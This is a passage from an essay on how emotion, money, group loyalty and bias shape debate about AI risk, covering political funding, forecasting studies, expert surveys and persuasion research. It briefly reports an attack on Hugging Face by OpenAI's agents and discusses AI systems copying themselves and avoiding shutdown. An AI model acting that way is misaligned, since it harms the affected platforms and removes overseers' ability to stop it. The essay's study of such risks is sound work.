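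Opponents of regulation have money and interests too. Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a political fund that supports AI-friendly candidates and campaigns against those who want to regulate AI. Basu reports that Sacks has endorsed an operation of more than $100 million to promote Trump's AI agenda in the midterms and punish candidates who favour tougher rules. According to the Daily Beast, Sacks remained tied to a venture capital firm with large AI investments while he helped write AI policy, although Lichtenberg reports that the firm moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI. Trump's financial disclosures show that he spent millions of dollars on shares in companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft.

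The totals are not comparable because the $1 billion covers many years and includes scientific research, some of it at AI companies, while the $100 million is for a single election. The interests also don't fall into two clear sides. Brockman was funding opponents of regulation while Altman, his colleague at OpenAI, endorsed a slower pace. According to a *New York Times* headline that Shapira lists, Brockman later backed out of a second donation of $25 million. Musk also supported Amodei's call, but then advised Trump against an industry-funded regulator.

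In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was attacking people who warn about AI. He collected more than 10,000 posts from Twitter, now X, and sorted them into nine kinds of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Every kind became more common right after Coxon resigned, and many of the posts came from accounts with links to the White House, AI investors or political groups they fund. Johnston sympathises with the people giving warnings, but he concedes that well-funded groups support them.

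His count does not prove coordination, because shocking news would cause a sudden rise even if everyone reacted independently. He searched for posts that made these attacks but not for posts attacking the other side. Some of the busiest accounts had no known connection with the industry. His evidence is much like Sacks's evidence about Coxon, since in both cases an organised network helped to spread a message that may still be true.

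### Apocalyptic language and violence

In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. Abrams (2026) reports in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that the suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI would probably end the human race. He had also written a manifesto with a list of AI leaders to kill.

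Abrams argues that people who believe the end is near become more willing to take risks and support extreme actions, since ordinary rules seem to matter less when everyone is about to die. The Islamic State and white supremacist groups have used visions of collapse to encourage such actions. Abrams also mentions the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity and embraced violence to stop it. Abrams recommends that leaders of AI companies describe the dangers factually rather than hide them, and back up their words with careful development.

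The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it consists of a few cases and some comparisons with other movements. In the Politico poll, 37% of Americans, or roughly 100 million adults, saw at least a significant risk that AI would destroy humanity, and almost none of them have attacked anyone. Apocalyptic language could still double a very small rate of violence, but there have been too few attacks to tell. It is also unclear whether the language or the belief matters. Someone convinced by a calm technical report that AI will kill his family may be as dangerous as someone convinced by apocalyptic language.

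People who give these warnings can also object that a real danger of extinction would be worth mentioning even if a few listeners reacted violently. Doctors warn the public about an epidemic even though somebody might attack a laboratory. This justifies stating the danger, but not every way of stating it. Saying "The chance is above 10%" gives listeners an estimate to dispute without also giving them somebody to blame, as "They are gambling with our lives" does.

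Violence also requires other beliefs, such as that an attack would make anyone safer. Killing one chief executive would leave his company and its competitors in place, and would probably make governments less willing to listen to critics. The people who are most alarmed can therefore say, without lowering their estimate of the danger, that violence is wrong and would not work.

The same concern applies to the language of people who dismiss the warnings. Trump called demands for regulation "treasonous", and Andreessen compared delay to murder. If angry listeners sometimes act on what they hear, calling critics traitors or killers could put them in danger too. Abrams discusses only violence against the technology industry and gives no evidence on how often such language leads to violence against critics.

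## When a feeling or a group's judgement is good evidence

People on each side of the AI dispute attribute their opponents' views to fear, money or loyalty, sometimes correctly. But even when a feeling or a group did produce a belief about a risk, there is still the question of whether to discard the belief, respect it or treat it as a clue. Scholars of law and philosophy disagree about this, mainly because they disagree about what emotions do.

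### Errors, values and moral perception

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who named probability neglect, thinks strong feelings about risk are mostly a source of error. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that fears grow as people repeat them to each other. A government that follows these fears may spend a fortune on a tiny danger and neglect a large one. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) describes his remedy as giving more authority to experts whom politicians cannot easily pressure. He thinks governments should respond to people's values but not to their mistakes.

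Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), replies that many apparent mistakes are expressions of values. He calls Sunstein's account the "irrational weigher" theory, because it treats people as bad at weighing costs and benefits. In his "cultural evaluator" theory, emotion lets a person perceive which attitude to a danger fits what she cares about. He borrows Martha Nussbaum's idea that emotions are judgements of value. Grief, for example, is the accurate response to the death of someone you loved.

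Kahan argues that the same vivid event makes different people afraid of different things. After a school shooting, egalitarians and communitarians picture the dead children and become more worried about guns. Hierarchical and individualistic people think of the teachers who were legally barred from bringing a gun to school, and become more worried about gun control. Kahan sees no reason to call either reaction biased.

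He also cites a survey in which 87% of people who opposed stricter gun control agreed that it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens owning guns for self-protection, even if gun control greatly reduced crime. This is good evidence that their opposition did not depend on crime figures. But it also shows that they could oppose gun control without denying that it saves lives. Someone who concludes that guns are safe because she dislikes gun control has made a mistake about guns, even if her dislike accurately reflects her values.

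Kahan used the nanotechnology survey to test his theory against Sunstein's. If Sunstein is right that people use feelings to make up for missing information, feelings should matter less to people who know more. Kahan thinks people need information before they can see what a technology means for their values, so he expected feelings to matter more to the well informed, and he reports that they did. However, well-informed people may have worked out whether nanotechnology was dangerous and then liked or disliked it for that reason. Kahan rejects this explanation because he thinks other experiments show that feelings come first, but those experiments leave it uncertain whether feelings shape judgements of danger or the reverse.

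Sunstein's remedy also depends on experts being free of the influences he distrusts in the public. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, argue that cultural values affect experts' assessments too, and toxicologists saw less risk in the chemicals they liked. Yet experts' risk ratings have followed yearly deaths more closely than the public's, so they are still useful evidence of how many people a hazard kills. In a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), Kahan even suggested in Sunstein's defence that arguments about costs and benefits may help people with opposing values avoid an open fight over whose values the law should endorse.

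A government that wanted to respect emotions would face practical difficulties. Huang, in *Diverse Conceptions of Emotions in Risk Regulation*, points out that emotions about a risk vary between people, times and situations, so officials would have to choose among them. Stocker (2008) adds that people usually know the values behind their emotions only in outline. A voter who feels uneasy about AI may not know whether she is worried about her job, fairness or human control.

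In *Risk, Technology, and Moral Emotions* (2018), the philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that feelings such as sympathy and indignation can alert people to moral features of a risk that expected deaths leave out, including whether people agreed to it and whether those in danger share the benefits. Kahan's main test of an emotion is whether it fits a person's own values, but Roeser thinks an emotion can also be right or wrong about the moral question, so people should examine it using other emotions as well as facts and arguments. *Emotions and risk regulation* makes the related criticism that the standard notion of risk leaves out an essential role of emotion.

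Each of these theories can explain part of one person's reaction. Suppose a company wants to bury radioactive waste near a poor village, and engineers estimate a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal leak each year. A villager is frightened and angry. If a one-in-a-billion chance would frighten her just as much, Sunstein is right that her fear is no guide to the probability. She may also be angry that a richer town produced the waste and nobody consulted the village. Roeser would point out that the engineers' figure can be correct and still omit this injustice. If the villager would accept the same danger from a village cooperative, Kahan could say that her reaction expresses her opinion of big business.

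So the villager's anger may be good evidence of unfairness but poor evidence about leaks. Officials need to find out what she is reacting to before they can use her anger as evidence.

### When feelings mislead

In *Rational Actors and Rational Fools*, Slovic (2000) takes a position between Sunstein's and Roeser's. He thinks people cannot choose rationally without feelings, but that feelings can mislead them. Whether a feeling is good evidence depends largely on how the person acquired it. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, jointly concluded in 2009 that it deserves trust only when the subject has regular patterns and the expert has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn them. An engineer who has repaired hundreds of pumps may be right to feel uneasy about a noise before she can explain it. Nobody has had comparable practice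 with AI systems that are more capable than people.

Slovic and colleagues identify two main ways in which affect misleads. One is deliberate manipulation, such as by advertisers. In one experiment Slovic describes, researchers flashed a smiling or frowning face for 1/250 of a second before showing a Chinese character. Participants preferred the characters that followed smiles, and showing the opposite face later did not undo the preference. Psychologists have since questioned much of the research on such brief images, but images that people notice can influence them too. A company can show AI beside a recovering child, and a campaigner can show it beside a skull, though neither picture contains any information about how likely a disaster is.

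The other problem is that some facts produce feelings that are too strong or too weak. Slovic found that people gave more support to an airport safety measure that would save 98% of 150 lives at risk than to one that would save 150 lives. The percentage sounds almost perfect, while 150 is hard to judge on its own. Each person saw only one description, and Slovic notes that anyone who compared the two would give more support to saving all 150. Comparing options side by side is therefore one way to correct a feeling that does not reflect the numbers.

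People may also have no feeling about a harm they have never experienced. The economist Kip Viscusi asked more than 3,000 Americans aged 16 or over how many of 100 smokers would get lung cancer because they smoked. The average answer was 43, while Viscusi estimated the true figure to be between five and ten. He concluded that young smokers knew the risks and had made a rational choice. Slovic argues instead that experiential thinking misleads them. A 16-year-old may give a high number in a survey without being able to imagine what it is like to be addicted or seriously ill.

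Nobody has experienced human extinction either, so feeling calm about it is no evidence of how likely it is, and neither is dread that comes from *Terminator*. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that evolution prepared people to fear snakes and heights, but not cars or guns. If so, people have even less reason to expect their fear to match the danger of a new technology.

### Where a belief came from

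Someone can reach a true belief for a bad reason. If a man refuses to board a plane because of a nightmare and the plane crashes, he was still right to stay at home. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

The origin of the man's belief does matter when other people want to use it as evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a warning should make them more worried only if he is more likely to give it when the danger is real. If he has a nightmare before every flight, he is equally likely to refuse a safe plane and a dangerous one, so his refusal should leave other passengers' beliefs about the plane unchanged. It gives them no reason to think the plane is safer, either. People make that mistake when they treat an opponent's bias as proof that he is wrong.

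Most biases don't completely determine whether someone gives a warning. Suppose a listener thinks a danger from AI has a 10% chance of being real, or odds of 1 to 9. A campaigner would warn of it with probability 0.95 if it were real and 0.9 if it were not, so his warning raises the listener's estimate only to about 10.5%. A developer with a lot to lose would warn with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.02 if it were not. The developer's warning is 15 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises the estimate to about 63%. By the same reasoning, reassurance from a campaigner is more informative than reassurance from a company.

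However, in an industry with 1,000 such developers, about 20 would warn even if there were no danger, and journalists would probably interview them. A listener who hears one of these warnings should therefore ask how many other developers looked at the same evidence and were not worried.

The number of people in a group who share a belief can be misleading too. If each of ten engineers is twice as likely to be concerned about a system when the danger is real as when it isn't, and all ten become concerned after examining it independently, the odds that the danger is real are multiplied by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one engineer examines it and the other nine copy her, the odds only double. Most real groups fall somewhere in between. Their judgement is better evidence when several members have checked for themselves and when members can disagree without losing friends or a job.

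Listeners who can check an argument themselves need to worry less about who made it. If a company publishes its shutdown tests in enough detail, outsiders can repeat them to find out whether the system shuts down, whatever the company's motives. Motives still matter if the company chose which tests to publish.

### Seeing bias in other people

In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), the psychologists Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross found that people notice bias much more readily in others than in themselves. Participants rated themselves as less susceptible to various biases than the average American, their classmates or other travellers at an airport. In another study, people who had rated themselves as better than average still insisted that their ratings were accurate after reading about the tendency to overrate oneself. In a further study, participants judged a test less valid when they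 had done badly on it. They considered such reasoning biased in other people but not in themselves.

One likely reason is that people look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts. Someone who judges a company's safety tests too harshly because she dislikes the company will remember only the flaws she found in them. She cannot see her opponents' thoughts, so she looks for bias in their conclusions and interests instead. High intelligence does not seem to help much. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who did better on cognitive tests had blind spots at least as large as everyone else's.

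Anyone who wants to diagnose bias in the AI debate can find material on both sides.

| Influence | How it could exaggerate the danger | How it could hide the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid examples | She has seen many films about murderous robots. | She cannot remember any human extinction. |
| Work | Her charity depends on worried donors. | Her shares depend on confident investors. |
| Friends | Everyone she respects expects a disaster. | Everyone she respects laughs at the idea. |
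| Existing attitude | She dislikes technology companies. | She hopes that AI will cure her illness. |

Even if these diagnoses are all correct, they don't establish how likely a disaster is. A fair critic would have to show that one side is more biased than the other, which is difficult even for psychologists. In *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), researchers who disagreed about whether conservatives are more rigid than liberals worked together to test how well 6,181 Americans updated their beliefs when given evidence. The researchers found only very small differences between the political sides.

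### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why well-informed people disagree about existential risk from AI. The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about the risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

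Over eight weeks, the participants read, exchanged arguments on a forum and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
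| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force deciding the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

In these estimates, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The estimates therefore exclude a world in which AI permanently took control but left billions of people alive, which many people would count as an existential catastrophe.

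The groups barely moved towards each other. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, not to the sceptics' arguments. To reach the concerned group's median estimate at the end, the sceptics would have needed evidence that was about 200 times as likely to appear if the danger was real as if it was not.

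Misunderstanding does not seem to explain this. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Most participants also said they were satisfied with the opposing group.

Rosenberg and colleagues next looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 candidates. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the disagreement was about later events and what kinds of reasoning to trust.

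The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everybody is very hard. They gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, and was more willing to trust theory. Both starting points are reasonable, and neither obviously comes from liking or disliking AI.

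The median sceptic gave severe harm a 30% chance over the next 1,000 years, which also counts against a simple explanation based on affect. People who saw little danger because they liked AI should have expected little harm in any century. Several sceptics said that even a 1% risk of catastrophe was very high. But distant harms frighten people less, so people may find it easier to admit a danger that will arrive after their death.

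Group influence is harder to rule out. For both the concerned participants and the sceptics, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that participants would take this as a sign of surprising new information. But people may also follow their peers to fit in, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations. Recruitment adds to the difficulty, because many of the concerned participants came through the effective altruism network and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Participants may have held their views before joining these circles or picked them up there.

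People can keep disagreeing without being biased. In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must agree if they begin with the same probabilities, follow Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of each other's estimates. So the participants could have kept disagreeing honestly if they began with different assumptions or doubted each other's reasoning. Nobody measured their feelings about AI or their loyalty to a group, so the study cannot show how much either contributed to their disagreement.

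### Do sceptical experts know the arguments?

Some people who worry about AI think that sceptics aren't properly familiar with the case for worrying. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found some support for this. Of these experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things such as resources and their own survival. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation in their views.

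Field found two clusters of beliefs among experts. Some saw AI as a tool that people can always switch off, while others expected advanced systems to behave like agents that try to preserve themselves. Among experts who knew about scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

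Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. But experts who were already worried had more reason to learn these terms, and some learned them as part of a community that worries about AI. Familiarity could therefore reflect group membership as well as knowledge. The most concerned experts were also slightly less familiar with some standard ideas in machine learning, so a sceptic could attribute their concern to unfamiliarity too.

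Two findings count against unfamiliarity as the main explanation. Field asked his participants to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about AI or other technologies, and found no significant change in their views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the forecasting project spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views.

The experts' answers were also less tribal than the two clusters suggest. While 43% thought that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% held both views. Experts in industry were slightly firmer than safety researchers in rejecting the claim that safety work wastes time, which would be surprising if they were defending their employers. But these averages appear to come from only 14 people in industry and seven safety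 researchers, and only about a tenth of the experts Field emailed took part.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Some of the disagreement has become easier to test. In an earlier tournament that the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters predicted that an AI system would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that both groups had badly underestimated progress, and superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to the AI test results that occurred.

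This is evidence against the sceptics' assumption of slow change, at least for AI's abilities, but it is much weaker evidence about extinction. Both sides in the 2023 project already expected very capable AI by 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that faster progress on many abilities would not have changed either side's estimates much. The sceptics said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was such a demonstration, although it did not show that the agents could survive an attempt to shut them down. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether the attack changed the sceptics' views more than eight weeks of argument had.

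## What makes people more willing to consider a warning

The sceptics in the forecasting project hardly changed their estimates, but they did consider the arguments. Many people reject a warning without considering the arguments for it, because they feel accused, dislike the remedy or distrust the speaker. Psychologists have tried several ways to remove these obstacles, mostly with small or short-lived effects.

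### Affirming the listener's values first

Someone who feels accused by a warning may reject it to protect her self-respect. Self-affirmation is meant to prevent this by having her first think about something else she values in herself, such as her friendships or her skill at a sport. According to the theory, a person who already feels good and capable has less need to defend a particular belief.

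Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000), in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*, studied 72 students with strong opinions about capital punishment. Some wrote about a quality they valued in themselves, such as a sense of humour, while the others listed everything they had eaten or drunk in the past 48 hours. All of them then read a report that contradicted their opinion. The students who had written about themselves responded more favourably to the report, but they did not change their attitude to the death penalty any more than the others did.

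The researchers then tried a stronger method on 80 students, telling some that they had scored in the top 5% on a test of social perceptiveness. Of those told this, 62% moved at least two points towards the report on a seven-point scale, compared with 40% of those told nothing about their score. With only about 40 students in each group, the true difference could be from 1 to 44 percentage points.

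Later results on self-affirmation vary by subject. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015) combined 144 tests involving health information. Self-affirmation made people slightly more accepting of the message (d = 0.17), so the average affirmed person was more accepting than about 57% of the comparison group. The effect on behaviour was somewhat larger (d = 0.32). In politics, eight research teams pooled 11 experiments on outcomes such as conspiracy beliefs and hostility to the other party, and found no consistent benefit. Among the people who should benefit most according to the theory, the additional effect averaged 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a margin of about 0.01. Some of those experiments were small and none exactly repeated an earlier one, but together they give little reason to expect self-affirmation to help in a dispute that has become partisan.

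Self-affirmation is also hard to use in conversation. Someone who wants to warn an engineer about AI can't easily ask her to write about her sense of humour first. Praising her work on AI instead might remind her how much she has invested in it, whereas Cohen and colleagues thought self-affirmation works by reminding people that their worth does not depend on the subject in dispute.

### Offering a remedy the listener can accept

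If people doubt a danger because they dislike the remedy, a more attractive remedy should make them more willing to believe in the danger. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, tested this on about 3,000 people, half in the United States and half in England. Each participant read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide. In another, they called for more investment in geoengineering, large-scale technology to counteract climate change, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The third was about who should pay for a town's traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, which said climate change would be harder to stop than scientists had thought, and judged how sound the research was.

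An earlier version of the paper, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, gives the results. Hierarchical individualists, who tend to doubt environmental dangers, rated the research 0.17 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the story about limits. Egalitarian communitarians, who usually worry about the climate, rated it 0.20 lower. The two groups therefore moved closer together partly because egalitarian communitarians became less convinced.

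The groups disagreed about as much after the geoengineering story as after the one about traffic lights. This suggests that geoengineering only avoided the extra division that the story about limits caused, especially in the United States. The groups' disagreement about how dangerous climate change is did not differ significantly between the three stories. Campbell and Kay found a much larger effect among Republicans, but both results could depend on what people inferred about the source from the remedy.

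The experiment's invented news story presented geoengineering as a more effective alternative to stricter limits. In Skeptical Science's *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* (2015), Andy Skuce objects that neither mainstream scientists nor even advocates of geoengineering believe this. If he is right, the experiment shows how people respond to a remedy that scientists could not honestly have offered them.

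The same problem would arise with AI. A speaker who thinks only a pause would work should not tell an engineer that voluntary testing is enough, even if she would prefer to hear that. If he thinks several remedies could work, he can truthfully mention one she might accept. In the experiments on fear appeals, people also responded better when they heard about an effective action they could take.

### Using the listener's moral terms

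An argument can put people off by appealing to values they associate with the other side. Moral reframing means defending the same conclusion with values the listener already holds. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it with political arguments. According to Stanford News (2015), conservatives found arguments for same-sex marriage based on fairness and equality significantly less persuasive than one that fitted their own values. Reframing also made arguments about national health insurance more persuasive to conservatives, and arguments about military spending more persuasive to liberals.

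People seldom appeal to the other side's values unprompted. Feinberg and Willer asked 93 liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and offered the chance of a $50 bonus for success. 74% appealed to typically liberal values and only 9% to typically conservative ones. About a third contradicted conservative values, for example by telling readers to keep their religion out of the law.

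The replication record for moral reframing is mixed. *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates* (2023) reports two experiments, one preregistered, with 4,138 people. A fictional presidential candidate gained support by defending progressive economic policies in terms of values such as patriotism. The preregistered experiment in *Green and Good?* (2024), with 715 American adults, found no benefit from matching a climate change message to their moral values, although a mismatch made the message seem less effective. Avoiding words that offend a listener's values may therefore matter more than finding words that appeal to them.

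Short messages of any kind seem to have modest effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes by one to four percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes. The effects differed little between the parties, which casts doubt on the idea that tailoring a message to one party makes it much more persuasive to that party's supporters.

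Some people also consider moral reframing dishonest. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) found that opposition to using it came from concerns about integrity. An atheist who tells Christians that uncontrolled AI would offend God is pretending to have a reason he doesn't. He could honestly say that uncontrolled AI might remove parents from their children's upbringing, if he believes this and cares about it too.

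### Own-side messengers and unexpected agreement

People may dismiss a warning just because they see the speaker as an opponent, and a messenger from their own side removes that reason. The HPV vaccine experiment, in which switching the experts narrowed the gap between cultural groups, is the best evidence that this can affect beliefs about risk. But a warmer reception does not always lead to action, and it did not in the Austrian vaccine study.

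An opponent can also surprise people by agreeing with them. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used an AI chatbot to vary a speaker's party and opinion independently, which is difficult with real people because the two usually go together. In September 2025, each of 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans chose a political issue and described their position on it. The chatbot then played a Democrat or a Republican and agreed or disagreed with them for up to four exchanges.

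Before and after the conversation, participants rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. At the start, they felt on average 47.5 points warmer towards their own party. Kim and colleagues compared each version of the conversation with the most ordinary one, in which a member of the participant's own party agreed. The gap in warmth was smaller after either kind of surprise. It was 5.3 points smaller when an opponent agreed, mostly because participants felt warmer towards the other party, and 3.1 points smaller when someone from their own party disagreed, mostly because they felt colder towards their own party.

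Participants did not change their positions on the issue itself. After at least four weeks, nearly all the effects had disappeared. Kim and colleagues preregistered the experiment, but not the analysis comparing the two surprising conversations with the two predictable ones. A conversation with a disagreeing opponent also seemed to reduce the gap in warmth by 3.0 points, but this result did not hold among participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's opinion. The chatbot was polite throughout, which may have helped.

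People also enjoyed the surprising conversations less than those in which their own side agreed with them. They were least satisfied when a member of their own party disagreed with them. An engineer who warns her colleagues about AI may therefore get a fairer hearing than an outsider would, but her colleagues may not appreciate the warning.

None of this shows that unexpected agreement makes a warning more believable. A campaigner who tells AI developers that he shares their hopes for new medicines may seem less hostile for a while, and they may listen longer. He should say so only if it is true, and he still needs evidence about the danger.

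### Habits for the listener

Listeners can help by rating a technology's risks and benefits separately and without haste, so that one feeling is less likely to determine both ratings. The evidence for this is indirect. The inverse relationship between perceived risks and benefits was weaker among Finucane's students when they had no time limit, and it almost vanished among the Americans whom Fox-Glassman and Weber told to ignore benefits when judging risks. But neither team checked whether people's ratings became more accurate, or asked them to respond to a speaker's warning.

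Another habit is to restate a warning in words its author would accept before answering it. Mike Johnson's reply to Coxon's warning did not do this, because it ignored the word "could". For warnings, this habit is still mainly advice rather than a tested method. Selterman, Welker and Duong (2025) used an app to teach people about ethical disagreement and then assessed how well they could put arguments in other people's moral terms. That skill is related, but it is for people making an argument rather than responding to one. Restating a warning may stop people from attacking a claim that nobody made, but it will not settle a real disagreement about probabilities, such as the one in the forecasting project.

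A listener can also ask whether the same evidence would persuade her if it pointed the other way. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston had students ask themselves this while reading conflicting studies of the death penalty. Asking the question reduced their bias towards the study that supported their own view, whereas telling students to be fair did not.

If a listener rejects a warning because the researchers tested only one AI system, she should ask whether she would have raised that objection to a reassuring result from the same test. This question is most useful for specific criticisms like that one, because a surprising result deserves more checking than an expected one.

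### Two warnings rewritten

Speakers can make these habits easier by stating the risk, the overall judgement and the policy separately. The table shows how to do this with two invented warnings. The 5% is also invented, but the figure for embryos comes from the experiment by Egli's team.

| | AI | Embryo editing |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "AI companies are racing to kill us all, and somebody has to stop them." | "Designer babies are an abomination, and greedy clinics will give us a generation of sick children." |
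| Claim of risk | "If companies build AI that outperforms people at most tasks, I think there is a 5% chance that we permanently lose control of it by 2050." | "In a recent experiment, nearly 80% of the embryos had edits that differed from cell to cell. A child born from such an embryo could have a disease that no earlier test had revealed." |
| Overall judgement | "AI could help to cure many diseases, but getting the cures sooner is not worth a 5% chance of that." | "For parents who can have a healthy child in another way, the risk outweighs the benefit. I would also object to choosing a child's height if editing were perfectly safe." |
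| Proposed policy | "Governments should halt the training of more capable systems until independent testers can show that people can switch them off." | "Clinics should not start pregnancies with edited embryos until researchers can show that it is safe. Laboratory research should continue." |

The revised AI warning replaces the certainty of "kill us all" with a probability, a condition and a date, so a listener can dispute the 5% without claiming there is no danger. The original also implied that the companies want to kill people. If the speaker has evidence that they are careless, he should present it as a separate claim. The new version mentions a benefit because listeners who hear only about the risk might also lower their estimate of the benefits. The policy is as strict as before, but listeners now know who should act and when the halt would end.

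The revised warning about embryos replaces the prediction of a generation of sick children with a result that others can check. The moral objection expressed by "abomination" is now part of the overall judgement, where the speaker admits that better safety would not remove it. A critic could apply the reversal test to the consequences of choosing taller children, but not to the risk of disease. The revision omits "greedy" because the word gives no information about embryos. The speaker does not want to end all research, but the original left listeners to guess whether he did.

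None of the experiments described here tested warnings rewritten in this way, so these changes are only advice. They could even make a warning less convincing. A listener who hates the idea of a halt may doubt the danger as soon as she hears the policy. But if the speaker leaves the policy out, she may imagine something worse, and she would be right to feel misled when she later learns what he wants.

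A critic can use the same form to answer the AI warning:

- Claim of risk: "I put the chance at 0.5%, because I expect failures in weaker systems to teach engineers how to control stronger ones."
- Overall judgement: "Losing control would be a catastrophe, but at 0.5% I think the benefits are worth the risk."
- Proposed policy: "A halt would cost too much. I would require independent shutdown tests before each release."

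Simple arithmetic shows how much the two still disagree. Suppose they both value the loss at 1,000 units. A halt would remove the risk but lose 10 units in delayed benefits, and testing would halve the risk but lose 0.5 units. The table shows the expected loss each policy would prevent, minus the units lost by adopting it.

| | Halt | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker, who thinks the chance is 5% | 50 − 10 = 40 | 25 − 0.5 = 24.5 |
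| Critic, who thinks the chance is 0.5% | 5 − 10 = −5 | 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |

The speaker prefers a halt and the critic opposes one, but both would prefer testing to nothing. They might never discover this while arguing about whether AI is good or bad. With embryo editing, a critic might accept the claim about disease and the ban on pregnancies, and reject only the objection to choosing a child's height.

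### Persuading people of false warnings

A dishonest speaker can use most of these techniques too. Cohen and colleagues invented the report on capital punishment that they used in their study. Supporters of the death penalty read a version saying that it increased murders, while opponents read one saying that it reduced them. The two versions could not both be right, yet the researchers found no sign that self-affirmation worked for only one of them. Moral reframing can also help both good and bad arguments, and a company or campaign can pay someone from the listener's own side to deliver either kind.

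A technique for presenting warnings should help people tell true warnings from false ones, not just make all warnings more persuasive. Suppose people believe 30% of true warnings and 10% of false ones, and a technique raises these figures to 45% and 15%. If true and false warnings are equally common, true warnings make up 75% of those people believe, both before and after. A better technique would raise belief in true warnings to 45% but leave belief in false ones at 10%, which would increase that share to about 82%.

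Self-affirmation may do more than make people agreeable. In a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues, affirmed participants were more critical of a speaker who shared their views on abortion, and less confident in those views. But harsher judgments of an ally are not necessarily more accurate. To measure accuracy, researchers would have to give people both sound and faulty warnings and see whether self-affirmation helped them tell the two apart.
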